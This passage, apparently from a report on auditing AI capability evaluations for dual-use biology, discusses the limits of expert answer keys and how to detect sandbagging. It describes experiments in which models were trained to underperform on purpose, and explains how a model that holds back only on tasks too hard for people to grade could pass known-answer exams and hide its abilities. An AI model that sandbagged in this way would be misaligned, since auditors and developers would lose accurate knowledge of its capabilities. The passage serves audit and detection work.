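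Readers of a developer's safety report should be able to see which kind of check it relies on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for such reports, requires developers at minimum to state whether they compared an automated grader with experts, compared it with another grader, or made no comparison. For full credit, they must also publish the level of agreement as a number.

### When the model knows more than the examiners

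All of these checks use experts as the standard, which becomes a problem as models outperform them. Specialists averaged only about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, whose answer key is based on the question writers' experience and review by other experts. A question's writer may well know how the problem turned out, but for everyone else the answer is a considered opinion shared by a few experts.

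An answer key can be correct even if experts score low on average. A virologist who has spent months tracking down one fault can write a question that most colleagues would get wrong. If a hundred virologists each did this with a different fault, the key would be sound, but no single person would score well on the exam. But experts could also score low if many of the key's answers reflected one laboratory's habits.

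The auditor can partly separate these explanations by going back to experts who missed a question and showing them the keyed answer and the reasons for it. If they say they should have thought of that, the key is probably right. If they still disagree, the question is disputed, and it makes little sense to mark a model down for missing it.

How much to trust the key in a disagreement also depends on how good the model is. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them. A model that knows 30% of the answers will miss about 665 of the questions with a correct key and correctly contradict the key on only 15 of the others, so when it disagrees with the key, it is nearly always wrong. A model that knows 95% of the answers will miss about 48 questions with a correct key and correctly contradict the key on about 48 with a wrong one, so it is right in only about half of its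 disagreements.

That calculation assumes that the model and the key go wrong independently. If both repeat the same textbook error, they agree and nobody notices.

When the model's answer disagrees with the key, experts could compare the two answers and the reasons for each, without knowing which is which. If they can't decide and the question is safe enough to test, someone could run the experiment. That would cost far more than grading, so it is realistic only for a handful of questions that would change the audit's conclusion.

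Expert labels limit automated grading too. Dev and colleagues warn against treating human marks as a gold standard, and they suspect that wrong labels and ambiguous questions may hide further improvement on their tests. Expert labels also limit fine-tuning, which Greenblatt and colleagues caution may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who write the demonstrations.

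### Do questions with keys predict the rest?

If a model isn't hiding its abilities, doing well on questions with answer keys is a reasonable sign that it will do fairly well on questions without them. Across the 11 models that Persaud and colleagues tested, scores correlated with general reasoning ability. But this correlation predicts how models will rank, not how well each will do. Results on easy questions are also a poor guide to results on hard ones. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks no longer reveal much about new models. It also found that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk, so an auditor who used only easy tasks would have seen little change.

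An auditor's options for a model that may be sandbagging depend on the question difficulty at which it starts to underperform. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to underperform on maths problems of every difficulty, then trained it on correct answers from one level of difficulty at a time. Performance returned at the other levels too. If hidden abilities always worked like this, an auditor could restore them by training the model on questions people can answer, then test it on questions they can't.

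Roger's addition models show why that may fail. He locked them only on long sums, to imitate a deceptive model that holds back on hard enough tasks. Training them on short sums with correct working didn't unlock the long ones, presumably because the models had never held back on short sums. A model that sandbagged only on tasks too hard for people to do could pass every known-answer exam without holding back and still hide the ability that mattered most.

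An auditor can at least rehearse, using the hardest questions that have answer keys as stand-ins for questions that don't. The auditor withholds the answers to these hard questions, tries to unlock the model using only easier ones, has a scoring model mark the results, and then checks them against the key. A method that misses a planted ability in the rehearsal can't be trusted on harder tasks, while finding it justifies some trust, though less the further the real task lies beyond anything the experts could mark.
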